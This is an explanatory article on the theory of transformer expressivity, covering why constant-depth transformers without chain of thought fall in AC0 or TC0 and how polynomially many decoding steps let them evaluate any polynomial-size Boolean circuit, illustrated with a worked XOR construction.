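# Chain of thought and transformer expressivity: how extra decoding steps let constant-precision transformers simulate polynomial-size circuits

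## What do chain of thought, expressivity and polynomial-size circuits mean?

Chain of thought (CoT) is text that a language model generates and reads back before it answers. The model produces this text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In their survey of the theory, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note that most modern language models rely on CoT.

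Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, argued that CoT does more than supply information about the task for the model to imitate. They cited earlier experiments in which the instruction "let's think step by step" alone improved results, and others in which worked examples helped even though their reasoning was wrong. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the form of CoT, in which the model writes something down and starts its next computation from what it wrote. They hypothesized that this lets a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, carry out longer sequences of dependent operations than it otherwise could.

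That is a hypothesis about what transformers can compute, so it needs a definition of the transformer and a standard for measuring computations. Theorists have settled on the Boolean circuit as that standard.

### One pass through a transformer

The model is a decoder-only transformer, the design behind GPT, Claude and Gemini. Given n input tokens, it produces one more. It starts from two tables, the token embedding, which holds a vector for every token in the vocabulary, and the position embedding, which holds a vector for every position in the sequence. At each position, the model adds the token's vector to the position's vector, giving a list of d numbers that encodes both the token and its position.

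A stack of L layers then updates these vectors. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately.

Attention is a weighted lookup. The layer multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update position i, it scores every position up to and including i by taking the inner product of that position's key with the query at i. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that add up to one. The layer then averages the values with these weights, multiplies the average by a fourth matrix, and adds the result to the vector at i. For example, if position 4 has a score of 10 with position 2 and a score of 0 with positions 1, 3 and 4, position 2 gets about 99.99% of the weight,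 and the layer in effect copies the value at position 2 into position 4.

The feed-forward part multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds a constant vector, replaces negative entries with zero, and then multiplies and adds once more. These operations can compute simple logic functions. For example, if a and b are bits, their AND is the larger of 0 and a + b − 1.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. Deployed models often pick at random among the high-scoring tokens, but in the theory the model always outputs the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. This makes the model a deterministic function from sequences to tokens.

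Li and colleagues leave out layer normalisation, a standard rescaling step, and say that their analysis extends to it with more careful treatment. Kolaitis and Sengupta warn that layer normalisation can change expressivity drastically, depending on how one models it.

A longer input gives the transformer more positions to work on in parallel but no more layers, so the number of operations it can do one after another stays the same.

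### The decoding recursion

A decoding step is one run of the model that produces one token. CoT consists of repeating the step, with each output appended to the input of the next run. If TF(x₁, …, xₙ) stands for the token that the model outputs on the input x₁, …, xₙ, then the output after i steps follows from a recursion:

TF¹(x₁, …, xₙ) = TF(x₁, …, xₙ)

TFⁱ(x₁, …, xₙ) = TFⁱ⁻¹(x₁, …, xₙ, TF(x₁, …, xₙ))

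A model with T steps of CoT writes T intermediate tokens and gives its answer in step T + 1.

For example, a model could compute parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, by writing the running parity after each bit. On the input 1011 it would write 1, 1, 0, 1, and the last value is the answer. Each step needs at most two bits, the token just written and the next bit of the input, however long the string is.

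Attention uses only the current and earlier positions, so adding a token at the end doesn't change any vector already computed. Each decoding step therefore adds one new column of L layers. The new column starts from a token that the previous column needed all L layers to produce, so each step adds to the serial computation.

### What expressivity theory counts

A model's expressivity is the set of functions it can compute under some setting of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Expressivity is uninteresting without limits on resources. Kolaitis and Sengupta list several proofs that a transformer with unbounded CoT can simulate any Turing machine, the standard idealisation of a general-purpose computer, and the earlier proofs also assume arbitrarily precise numbers. Theorists therefore limit the resources and ask how fast each one must grow with the input length n.

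Depth is the number of layers, L, which stays constant throughout this literature. Width, d, is the number of coordinates in the vector at each position. In the theorem of Li and colleagues, width grows as O(log n), meaning at most a constant multiple of log n, because n positions need n different position embeddings. Doubling the input length adds only a fixed number of coordinates.

Precision is the number of bits used to store each number, typically 16 or 32 in real systems. Li and colleagues mostly keep it constant as the input length n grows, whereas Kolaitis and Sengupta describe growth proportional to log n as the common choice. With constant precision, a transformer cannot spread its attention evenly over ever longer inputs, because a weight of 1/n eventually becomes too small to represent.

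The last resource is the number of decoding steps, T(n), which may be zero or grow like log n or any polynomial, such as n, n² or n³. Li and colleagues write CoT[T(n), d(n), s(n)] for the class of problems that constant-depth transformers can solve with T(n) steps, width d(n) and precision s(n), each up to a constant factor.

### Circuits and their classes

A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates, with wires that lead from n input bits to an output bit and never form a loop. Its size is the number of gates, which measures the total work. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which measures how long the work takes if every gate computes its output as soon as its inputs are ready. For example, computing the AND of 1,024 bits takes 1,023 two-input gates. The circuit has depth 1,023 if the gates form a chain and depth 10 if they form a balanced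 tree.

SIZE[T(n)] is the class of problems that circuits with O(T(n)) gates can solve. The other classes relevant here also restrict the circuits' depth, the types of gates, or how the circuits are obtained.

| Class | What defines it | A problem in the class |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant depth, polynomial size; AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs | Is any of the n bits a 1? |
| TC0 | As AC0, with MAJORITY gates added | Are more than half of the bits 1? Is the number of ones odd? |
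| NC1 | Depth O(log n), polynomial size; at most two inputs per gate | Do n permutations of five objects compose to the identity? |
| P | An algorithm that runs in polynomial time | What does a given circuit output on given inputs? |
| P/poly | Polynomial size, any depth, possibly an unrelated circuit for each n | All of the above, and some problems that no algorithm solves |

Mathematicians proved in the early 1980s that AC0 circuits, which have constant depth, polynomial size and AND, OR and NOT gates, cannot compute parity or majority. Adding MAJORITY gates makes parity easy to compute. A MAJORITY gate with some constant inputs added can test whether at least k of the bits are ones. The circuit runs this test for every k in parallel, combines neighbouring tests to find the exact count, and takes an OR over the odd counts.

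Composing permutations is harder because order matters. We can write a permutation of five objects as a list and define σ∘π as the list whose j-th entry is the entry of σ at place π(j). With σ = (2,1,3,4,5) and π = (2,3,4,5,1), σ∘π is (1,3,4,5,2) but π∘σ is (3,2,4,5,1). Grouping doesn't change the result, so a circuit can compose neighbours in pairs, then compose the results in pairs, and finish 1,024 permutations in ten rounds. This puts the problem in NC1. Barrington showed in 1986 that AC0 circuits can translate any problem in NC1 into this one, so it is among the hardest problems in NC1. If TC0 contained it, TC0 would equal NC1, which most complexity theorists doubt.

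The circuit value problem is to compute the output of a given circuit on given inputs. Evaluating the gates one by one solves it in polynomial time. Nobody knows a fast parallel method, and finding one would yield a fast parallel method for every problem in P. Li and colleagues call both this problem and permutation composition inherently serial. From my reading of the definitions, I think the label suits circuit value better, because composition has a parallel algorithm of logarithmic depth and only constant depth appears to be out of reach.

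Only part of this ordering has been proved. AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0, but Kolaitis and Sengupta list even the question of whether TC0 equals P as open, and recent progress has not changed this. In November 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that this result does not imply the corresponding separation for Boolean circuits or provide a technique for separating the traditional classes. Several statements about what transformers cannot do without CoT therefore rest on widely held conjectures.

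### One circuit per input length

A circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so solving a problem for inputs of every length takes a family of circuits, one for each length n. The family is uniform if a single efficient procedure can generate all of its circuits. In a non-uniform family, no such procedure need exist, and the circuits for lengths 100 and 101 may be unrelated. The ordering from AC0 up to P holds for uniform families. Without uniformity, even AC0 contains problems that no algorithm can solve.

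P/poly is also exactly the set of problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve when they receive, along with the input, an advice string of polynomial length that depends only on the input's length. Given a family of polynomial-size circuits, the advice can be a description of the circuit for that input length, which the algorithm then evaluates. Conversely, one can turn an algorithm with advice into a circuit for each input length and wire the advice into it.

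Some advice is practical. A well-known test for prime numbers checks a candidate against a few chosen values. For 32-bit numbers, the values 2, 7 and 61 always suffice, so a short list prepared in advance can replace random choices. Other advice cannot be computed. Suppose the input is n ones and the correct answer is "yes" exactly when the n-th computer program eventually halts. No algorithm solves this problem, yet for each n a trivial circuit does, because it only has to output one fixed bit.

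Li and colleagues define their transformer classes non-uniformly. Each input length n can have a transformer with its own weights, but the number of layers must be the same for all n. The weights and position embeddings then serve as the advice. A deployed model, by contrast, has to use one set of weights for every length up to its maximum.

### The result, and what it leaves to training

Li and colleagues proved that if circuits with T(n) gates can solve a problem, for any polynomial T(n), then transformers with constant depth, constant precision and O(log n) width can solve it in O(T(n)) decoding steps, roughly one step per gate. With polynomially many steps, these transformers can solve exactly the problems in P/poly. Constant-precision transformers can solve only problems in AC0 if they use no chain of thought or only O(log n) steps of it.

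Merrill and Sabharwal presented a closely related theorem at the same conference, ICLR 2024. As Kolaitis and Sengupta summarise it, transformers with polynomially many steps and O(log n) precision recognise exactly the problems in P, under an idealised form of attention that averages over the highest-scoring positions. This theorem uses a single transformer for all input lengths, whereas the other allows a different transformer for each length and gives P/poly. Neither gives reason to expect efficient solutions to problems such as finding a large clique in a network. Most theorists expect P/poly to exclude these problems, but proving this would also prove P ≠ NP, which was still open in December 2026 according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

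These theorems are all about expressivity. They don't address learnability, which is whether training on examples finds suitable weights. A proof that a transformer can evaluate a circuit constructs weights that do so, but it does not show that gradient descent, the usual training method, would find those weights, or that a model that learned the task on short inputs would also succeed on long ones.

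Negative results about expressivity imply more about training than positive ones do. If no setting of the weights computes a function, no amount of training will produce one that does. But the impossibility results describe what happens as n grows, so a model with enough layers and width may still compute the parity of twenty bits in a single pass.

The distinction also complicates experiments. A model trained on worked steps receives more labels per example than one trained on answers alone, so it might do better merely because of the extra labels. Li and colleagues tried to control for this with a training condition called "hint", in which the model has to predict the intermediate results but does not get them back as input.

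## What can a constant-depth transformer compute without intermediate tokens?

A transformer that has to answer at once makes a single pass through its L layers. Because L does not grow with the input, a circuit of constant depth ought to be able to imitate the whole pass, and Li and colleagues proved two precise versions of this claim. Theorem 3.1 covers constant precision. AC0 circuits can then compute whatever the transformer computes, even if its width grows like a polynomial in n. Theorem 3.2 covers numbers with O(log n) bits, for which the circuits also need MAJORITY gates, so these transformers lie inside TC0. Both bounds still hold when the model may write O(log n) intermediate tokens before it answers:

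T[poly(n), 1, 1] ⊆ CoT[log n, poly(n), 1, 1] ⊆ AC0

T[poly(n), log n, 0] ⊆ CoT[log n, poly(n), log n, 0] ⊆ TC0

T[…] is CoT[…] with zero steps. The last entry in both is the number of exponent bits in a floating-point number, which a computer stores as a string of digits multiplied by a power of two. Without exponent bits, the numbers are fixed-point, meaning evenly spaced, like amounts of money in whole cents.

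### Why addition is the hard part

A circuit can simulate a transformer by simulating its arithmetic operations, most of which are trivial at constant precision. Multiplying or dividing two numbers, taking an exponential, and replacing a negative number with zero each involve a constant number of bits, so a constant-size lookup table can compute them. The weights don't depend on the input, so the circuit can contain them as constants.

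Only the sums grow with n, and each layer performs seven of them in a row. It multiplies by matrices to get queries, keys and values, takes inner products of queries and keys, adds the exponentials in the softmax, averages the values, and multiplies by the output matrix. The feed-forward part then multiplies by two more matrices. Each of these steps sums at most d or at most n numbers. A 12-layer model therefore does 84 long sums one after another, plus one at the output, and everything else runs in parallel. The theorems follow if a constant-depth circuit can add n numbers and get the same answer as the transformer.

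Getting the same answer regardless of the order of addition is difficult because computers round. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right. It gets 100, because it rounds 100.4 back to 100 each time. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 1.2 and then 101. The 16-bit floating-point format has 11 significant binary digits, so a running sum of ones gets stuck at 2,048. The next number the format can store is 2,050, and 2,049 rounds back down.

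Earlier proofs avoided this problem by assuming that the transformer adds all n numbers exactly, with as many extra digits as that takes, and rounds once at the end. Exact addition gives the same total in any order, so a circuit can regroup the numbers. It uses MAJORITY gates to count the ones in every binary column in parallel, which leaves only about log n numbers to add, few enough for an AC0 circuit.

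In *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022), Merrill and Sabharwal placed log-precision transformers in uniform TC0. Strobl and colleagues survey such bounds in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023). In *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC⁰* (2024), Chiang showed that transformers stay in uniform TC0 even with polynomially many bits of precision. The proof sorts the numbers into blocks of similar magnitude, adds each block exactly, and uses only the two largest blocks to round the total correctly. Chiang concludes that, if TC0 differs from NC1, these transformers cannot evaluate Boolean formulas such as (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1) in a single pass, though they can check that the brackets match.

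Li and colleagues objected that real hardware rounds after each addition, so the exact-sum proofs may not apply to it. They define the sum step by step instead:

r₁ = x₁, and rᵢ = round(rᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ)

Here "round" picks the nearest number the format can store, and a total that is too large becomes the largest storable number. Chiang notes the disagreement and keeps the exact sum. Adding from left to right is also a simplification, since numerical software often adds numbers in a tree. Li and colleagues left that case for future work.

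### Why a rounded sum cannot count

The proof of Theorem 3.1 treats the running sum as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that updates its state after each symbol it reads. The state is the current value of the sum, and the symbol is the next number to add. With constant precision, the number of states is constant, at most 65,536 for 16-bit numbers.

AC0 circuits can't simulate some finite automata, including the one for parity. That automaton has two states, even and odd, and swaps them whenever it reads a 1. A rounded sum can't swap two states because rounding preserves order. If a ≥ b, then a + y ≥ b + y, and rounding both sides to the nearest storable number may make them equal but never reverses their order.

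This rules out counting in cycles of any length. Take any block of inputs, and let f(q) be the state that the automaton reaches when it starts in q and reads the whole block. Every step preserves order, so f does too. If f(q) ≥ q, applying f to both sides gives f(f(q)) ≥ f(q), and so on, so the state can only rise or stay the same as the block repeats. There are finitely many states, so it must eventually stop rising. If f(q) ≤ q, the state falls until it stops in the same way. Repeating a block therefore always leads to a fixed state rather than a cycle. Theorists call automata with this property counter-free, and McNaughton and Papert characterised the languages they recognise in 1971.

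To turn such an automaton into a circuit, Li and colleagues used Krohn and Rhodes's 1965 decomposition theorem, which breaks any finite automaton into a chain of simpler ones, each reading the input together with the states of those before it. When the original is counter-free, the simpler ones are all reset automata, in which each symbol either leaves the state unchanged or sets it to a particular value regardless of its previous value.

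A small example shows how this works. Take a register that can hold only 0, 1 or 2, starts at 0, and receives a series of inputs that are each +1 or −1. Sums outside the range get clipped. Two reset automata can track it:

- One stores the last input. If that was +1, the register now holds 1 or 2, and if it was −1, the register holds 0 or 1.
- The other stores whether the register holds the higher or the lower of those two candidates. Two +1s in a row set it to "higher", two −1s in a row set it to "lower", and a change of direction leaves it alone.

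Suppose the inputs are +1, +1, −1, +1, −1. The last input is −1, so the candidates are 0 and 1. The last repeated pair was +1, +1, so the register holds the higher candidate, 1. Adding step by step gives 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, which also ends at 1.

The state of a reset automaton depends only on the most recent symbol that reset it. An AC0 circuit can find that symbol by testing all positions at once instead of reading the sequence in order. For each position, a large AND gate checks that the symbol there is a reset and that no later symbol is, and a large OR gate combines the results. The chain of automata has constant length, so the construction has constant depth, and Chandra and colleagues showed in 1983 that O(n³) gates are enough. Stacking the circuits for every sum in every layer proves Theorem 3.1.

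The constants can be enormous because the depth of these circuits depends on the number of states. The theorem implies that a constant-precision transformer fails to count on sufficiently long inputs, but those inputs may be far longer than any real prompt. Even a plain running sum in 16-bit arithmetic counts ones correctly up to 2,048.

### Logarithmic precision

With O(log n) bits, the number of states grows polynomially in n, so the chain of reset automata no longer has constant length. Li and colleagues therefore prove Theorem 3.2 with a different argument, which applies to fixed-point numbers.

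Fixed-point numbers are all multiples of the same unit, so adding them causes no rounding error. However, a total outside the allowed range from −B to B is clipped to the nearer end. The circuit has to work out the effect of all the clipping without following the sum step by step.

The circuit first computes the exact running totals, ignoring the limits. It can compute all n of them in parallel, because adding n integers is in TC0. It then finds the last stretch in which the exact total rises or falls by at least 2B, the full width of the range. If the total falls, the clipped sum must reach the lower limit, whatever its value was when the fall began, so it is exactly −B at the lowest point. No clipping occurs after that point, because the exact total never drops below its low again and never rises by 2B. The final answer is therefore −B plus the change in the exact total since the low point.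 A rise works the same way with the upper limit.

Suppose the register holds whole numbers from −3 to 3 and the inputs are 2, 3, −4, −3, 2, 1. The exact running totals are 2, 5, 1, −2, 0, 1. The total falls by 7, from 5 to −2, which is more than the register's full width of 6, so the clipped sum at the low point is −3. The exact total then rises by 3, so the clipped sum ends at 0. Clipping at each step gives 2, 3, −1, −3, −1, 0, which also ends at 0. If the inputs contain no large rise or fall, the proof adds artificial numbers at the start that drive the sum to a limit and then back to x₁.

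Each stage uses only integer sums, maxima, minima and comparisons, all of which TC0 circuits can compute. But this method requires evenly spaced numbers, and floating-point numbers are further apart when they are larger, so the rounding error depends on the current size of the sum. Li and colleagues left open whether the TC0 bound holds for log-precision floating-point numbers that round after every addition, even with a constant number of exponent bits. The bound for this format, the closest to practice, therefore still assumes exact sums.

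### Why O(log n) intermediate tokens do not raise the bound

A constant-depth circuit can't run T decoding steps one after another if T grows with n. But if T is small, the circuit can check every possible sequence of T tokens in parallel.

Suppose the model writes T binary tokens before it answers. A circuit can simulate this by handling all 2ᵀ possible strings c₁…c_T in parallel. For each string, it contains T copies of the circuit for a single pass, and copy t receives the input followed by c₁…cₜ₋₁ and checks that the next token would be cₜ. One more copy per string computes the answer that would follow it. Greedy decoding is deterministic, so exactly one string passes all its checks, and a final layer of gates selects that string's answer. The whole circuit is only a few levels deeper than the circuit for a single pass.

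The circuit's size grows with the number of possible strings. With a two-token vocabulary and T = c log₂ n steps, there are 2^(c log₂ n) = n^c strings, which is polynomial in n. For n = 1,000, ten steps give 1,024 strings and thirty steps give about a billion, or roughly n³. One step per input bit would give 2^1000 strings, about 10^301, and the circuit would no longer have polynomial size. A larger vocabulary only changes the exponent. With 50,000 possible tokens, log₂ n steps give about n^15.6 strings, which is still polynomial.

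### Which gains from chain of thought are proved

At constant precision, intermediate tokens provably let transformers compute more, without relying on any unproven conjecture. AC0 circuits cannot compute parity, so by Theorem 3.1 no constant-depth, constant-precision transformer can compute it in a single pass for every input length, even with polynomial width. The same holds with O(log n) intermediate tokens. With O(n) tokens, a transformer of width O(log n) can compute parity by writing down the running parity.

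At logarithmic precision, parity no longer separates transformers with CoT from those without it, because TC0 contains parity. Li and colleagues used permutation composition instead. Transformers can solve it in O(n) steps of CoT, but if TC0 is smaller than NC1, no log-precision fixed-point transformer of constant depth and polynomial width can solve it in a single pass. In their experiments, trained models without CoT mostly did no better than random guessing. This agrees with the theory, but training can fail for other reasons, so it isn't evidence that TC0 and NC1 differ.

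For these wide log-precision transformers, proving that polynomially many steps of CoT add any power is equivalent to proving that TC0 is smaller than P/poly. Without CoT they compute exactly the problems in TC0 (proved in the discussion of width below), and with polynomially many steps they compute exactly those in P/poly. If the two classes were equal, a single pass through some larger constant number of layers could do everything CoT does. Nearly all complexity theorists expect the classes to differ, but no one has proved it.

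In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta listed as open the question of whether uniform TC0 equals P. The CoT result needs the statement that non-uniform TC0 circuits cannot solve everything in P/poly. Proving this is at least as hard as proving that uniform TC0 differs from P. If non-uniform TC0 circuits cannot solve everything in P/poly, they cannot solve the circuit value problem, so uniform TC0 circuits can't either. Since that problem is in P, uniform TC0 would not equal P.

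AI systems settled several old questions in complexity theory in autumn 2026, but apparently not whether TC0 is separate from NC1 or P. Lance Fortnow's catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists the theory results that OpenAI had released by 7 October, and none of the titles concerns such a separation. The closest are about depth-three circuits and about parity in a quantum version of AC0.

OpenAI's November lower bound for matrix multiplication, described in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), applies to arithmetic circuits, and so does that month's proof of VP ≠ VNP. Arithmetic circuits add and multiply numbers or other field elements as units, whereas Boolean circuits work on individual bits and can use non-algebraic methods, so neither result carries over to Boolean circuits. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not settle whether TC0 equals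 P, because it would only separate P from the larger class NP.

The refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis is a reason to keep conditional theorems apart from unconditional ones. The hypothesis says that solving 3-SAT, the standard problem of satisfying a logical formula, takes time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0, and researchers had derived many hardness results from it since 1999. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI refuted it in October. This has no direct bearing on TC0. But the belief that TC0 is smaller than NC1 also rests largely on the fact that many people have tried and failed to find TC0 circuits for the hardest problems in NC1, and that kind of evidence was misleading for 3-SAT.

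### An unconditional result for narrow transformers

Another way to avoid the conjectures is to limit the transformer more tightly. In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) measured a decoder by the product Hdp, where H is the number of attention heads (lookups a layer makes in parallel), d is the dimension of each head and p is the number of bits of precision. This product limits how much information a position can fetch in one layer. They call a transformer small if Hdp grows more slowly than every power of n. A small transformer can therefore use numbers with O(log n) bits, as long as Hd also grows more slowly than every power of n.

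Their task is a chain of table lookups. For a chain of two, the prompt contains a very long table B, then a shorter table A, a starting value, and a query. The model has to look up the starting value in A, combine the result with the query, and look up the combination in B. The general version has L tables, with longer tables earlier in the prompt.

The order of the prompt makes this hard. In a decoder, a position can attend only to earlier positions, so nothing in table B can depend on the starting value or the query, and later positions have to fetch entries from it. The position that holds the starting value can look up its entry in A in the first layer, but it cannot go on to B because it cannot attend to the query, which comes later. The last position has to collect the result from A in the second layer and can look into B only in the third.

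Chen and colleagues proved that an L-layer decoder cannot solve a chain of L tables unless it is large. It fails whenever Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L)), for any L up to roughly log log n. A model with L + 1 layers succeeds with only polylogarithmically many parameters (bounded by a power of log n). So does a single layer with L steps of CoT, since the model can write down the result of one lookup at each step and use it in the next.

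The proof treats the transformer as a communication game. Each part of the prompt belongs to a player, each layer is one round, and in each round a player may send questions to the players earlier in the prompt and receive short replies. The length of the replies a player receives is proportional to Hdp times the length of its own part of the prompt. Earlier players keep no record of the questions, because masking prevents them from attending to later text. Since each table is much longer than everything after it, the replies can reveal only a small part of it. Round by round, the proof constructs a large set of possible tables that all lead to the same messages. After L rounds, the last player has received the same messages for many versions of the longest table. These versions require different answers, so the player must be wrong on some of them.

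This argument doesn't rely on any conjecture about circuits, because the task is easy for circuits. *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) explains that the task is a repeated version of the index function, which returns the entry at a given position in a list. AC0 circuits can compute the index function and repeat it a constant number of times. The small decoder fails because of the combination of narrow communication and masking. An encoder, in which every position attends to the whole prompt, needs only O(log L) layers, because it can compose the tables in parallel. Chen and colleagues also showed that a similar lower bound for encoders would imply a breakthrough in circuit complexity, so their proof depends on masking.

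They describe this result as the first provable benefit of CoT that relies on no complexity conjecture. Arunachalam and colleagues more accurately call it the first unconditional limit on decoders beyond constant precision, since the parity result at constant precision is also unconditional.

No constant-depth transformer of constant precision can compute parity, however many layers it has, whereas the lookup task changes with L and can be solved with one extra layer. A constant number of CoT steps can therefore help with the lookup task, even though O(log n) steps do not raise the bounds of Theorems 3.1 and 3.2. Those bounds already allow polynomial width and any constant number of layers, which is enough to do the lookups without CoT.

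The lower bound also applies only to prompts far longer than those used in practice. The threshold for Hdp is n^(1/16) with one layer and n^(1/256) with two. A layer with 12 heads of dimension 64 and 16-bit numbers has Hdp = 12,288. With layers of this size, the theorem guarantees failure only on prompts of at least about 10^65 tokens for a one-layer model and about 10^1047 tokens for a two-layer model.

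## How do extra decoding steps let a transformer evaluate any polynomial-size circuit?

The AC0 bound no longer holds for constant-precision transformers that may write polynomially many tokens, because these can evaluate any polynomial-size circuit. Li and colleagues proved this as Theorem 3.3. For every polynomial T(n),

SIZE[T(n)] ⊆ CoT[T(n), log n, 1]

In words, evaluating a circuit with T(n) gates takes O(T(n)) decoding steps. Taking all polynomials together, and adding an easier argument in the other direction, gives

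P/poly = CoT[poly(n), log n, 1]

For any circuit, Li and colleagues give explicit weights for a two-layer transformer that computes one gate per decoding step and outputs the gate's value as its next token. The construction uses fixed-point numbers, but the theorem also covers floating-point formats because adding exponent bits can't reduce what a transformer can compute.

### Turning a circuit into a position table

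In a circuit with n inputs and T gates, we can assume that every gate is a two-input AND or a NOT, because x OR y equals NOT (NOT x AND NOT y). Replacing each OR this way multiplies the number of gates by at most four.

We can number the inputs 1 to n and the gates n + 1 to n + T so that each gate comes after the gates or inputs that feed it. Every circuit without loops has such an order, called a topological order. The first n tokens are the input bits, and each later token i is the output of gate i.

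A transformer produces token i from the vector at position i − 1, the last position so far. Li and colleagues therefore use the position embedding at i − 1 to store gate i's type and the numbers, or addresses, of its two inputs. The embedding also contains the position's own address, so that later positions can find the token there.

An address takes k bits, where k is log₂(n + T) rounded up. In the embedding, each bit is +1 for a one and −1 for a zero. The vector at position i − 1 has 3k + 6 coordinates:

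| Coordinates | Content | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Token i − 1, as 0 or 1 | Token embedding |
| 2 | Value of gate i's first input | Layer 1 |
| 3 | Value of gate i's second input | Layer 2 |
| 4 | Output of gate i | Layer 2 |
| 5 | c, which is 1 for AND and 0 for NOT | Position embedding |
| 6 to k + 5 | The position's own address, i − 1 | Position embedding |
| k + 6 to 2k + 5 | Address of the first input | Position embedding |
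| 2k + 6 to 3k + 5 | Address of the second input | Position embedding |
| 3k + 6 | The constant 1 | Position embedding |

Because T is polynomial in n, k grows like log n, and so does the width.

Each decoding step then works as follows:

1. The attention part of layer 1 compares the address of the first input with the own address of every position so far. It copies the token at the matching position into coordinate 2.
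2. The feed-forward part of layer 1 does nothing, because all its weights are zero.
3. The attention part of layer 2 copies the second input into coordinate 3 in the same way.
4. The feed-forward part of layer 2 computes the gate and puts the result in coordinate 4.
5. The output layer turns coordinate 4 into the next token.

If a and b are the two input values, the feed-forward part in step 4 computes

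relu(1 − a − c) + relu(a + b + c − 2)

where relu replaces a negative number with zero. For an AND gate, c = 1. The first term is then relu(−a), which is always 0, and the second is relu(a + b − 1), which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. For a NOT gate, c = 0. The first term is 1 − a, and the second is relu(a + b − 2), which is always 0. The same two terms therefore handle both gate types, and the value of b doesn't matter for a NOT.

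One layer could replace the two if it had two attention heads, because it could then fetch both inputs at once. Circuits with the same address length use the same attention and feed-forward weights, so only the position table differs between them.

### XOR in seven steps

The XOR of two bits is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. It equals (NOT (x₁ AND x₂)) AND (x₁ OR x₂), which takes seven gates using only AND and NOT. The inputs are nodes 1 and 2, and the gates are nodes 3 to 9. Nine nodes need 4-bit addresses, so the transformer has width 3 × 4 + 6 = 18.

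On the input 1, 0, the model runs as follows:

| Decoding step | Last position | Gate described there | Values fetched | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Gate 3 = AND(1, 2) | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | Gate 4 = NOT 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | Gate 5 = NOT 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | Gate 6 = NOT 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | Gate 7 = AND(5, 6) | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 7 | Gate 8 = NOT 7 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 8 | Gate 9 = AND(4, 8) | 1, 1 | 1 |

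The model writes 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, and the last token is the answer. Gates 5 to 8 compute the OR using AND and NOT gates.

In step 7, the vector at position 8 has the token 1 in its first coordinate and c = 1 in its fifth. Its two input addresses are 0100 and 1000, the binary forms of 4 and 8. Layer 1 finds position 4 and copies its token, 1. Layer 2 finds position 8, the current position, and copies its token, also 1. The feed-forward part computes relu(1 − 1 − 1) + relu(1 + 1 + 1 − 2) = 0 + 1 = 1.

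On the input 1, 1, the same weights and position table produce 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. The table stores the circuit, so only the tokens change with the input.

### An exact lookup with five-bit numbers

The hard part of the proof is the lookup. Softmax gives every position some positive weight, so copying exactly one token seems to need very large scores or very precise numbers. The precision must also stay constant as the addresses get longer.

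The natural approach is to take the inner product of the two addresses in their ±1 form. Each matching bit adds 1 and each differing bit subtracts 1, so a full match of k bits scores k and an address with one wrong bit scores k − 2. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, use this gap of 2 in their own construction, but it isn't enough by itself. After the exponential, the match gets only e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of each address with one wrong bit. With 20-bit addresses and every address in use, the match gets about 8% of the total weight even in exact arithmetic.

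With constant precision the inner product fails even earlier, because the running sum goes out of range. The XOR model can use multiples of 0.25 between −3.75 and 3.75, which take five bits each. With six-bit addresses, a full match gives the running sums 1, 2, 3, 3.75, 3.75, 3.75, since the total can't go above 3.75. If only the first bit is wrong, the sums are −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 3.75. Both end at 3.75, so the model can't tell the two addresses apart. Larger weights don't help, because later matches can still make up for an early mismatch.

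Li and colleagues solve this by making a mismatch permanent. Let B be the largest number the format can store, here 3.75. They put a constant after every address bit in both vectors. In the query the constant is 1. In the key it is −1, and they multiply the whole key by B. The terms of the inner product then come in pairs, one for the address bit and one for the constant:

- If the bits match, the pair is +B, then −B.
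- If they differ, the pair is −B, then −B again.

As long as every bit matches, each pair raises the running sum from 0 to B, and the constant brings it back to 0. The first mismatch lowers the sum to −B, and adding the constant leaves it there because the format can't go below −B. Every later pair also ends at −B, since a match raises the sum to 0 before the constant brings it back down, and a mismatch leaves it at −B.

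In step 7 of the XOR example, layer 1 looks for address 4, which is 0100. These are the running sums at the correct position and at position 6, whose address is 0110:

| Term | Position 4 (0100) | Position 6 (0110) |
|---|---|---|
| Bit 1 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 |
| Bit 2 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 |
| Bit 3 | 3.75 | −3.75 |
| Constant | 0 | −3.75 |
| Bit 4 | 3.75 | 0 |
| Constant | 0 | −3.75 |

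The exponential of 0 is 1. The exponential of −3.75 is about 0.024, which rounds to 0 when the precision is 0.25. The softmax therefore sums a single 1 and many exact zeros, so the matching position gets a weight of exactly 1 and the layer copies the token without error. The final scores are always 0 or −B, however long the address is, so the precision can stay the same as n grows.

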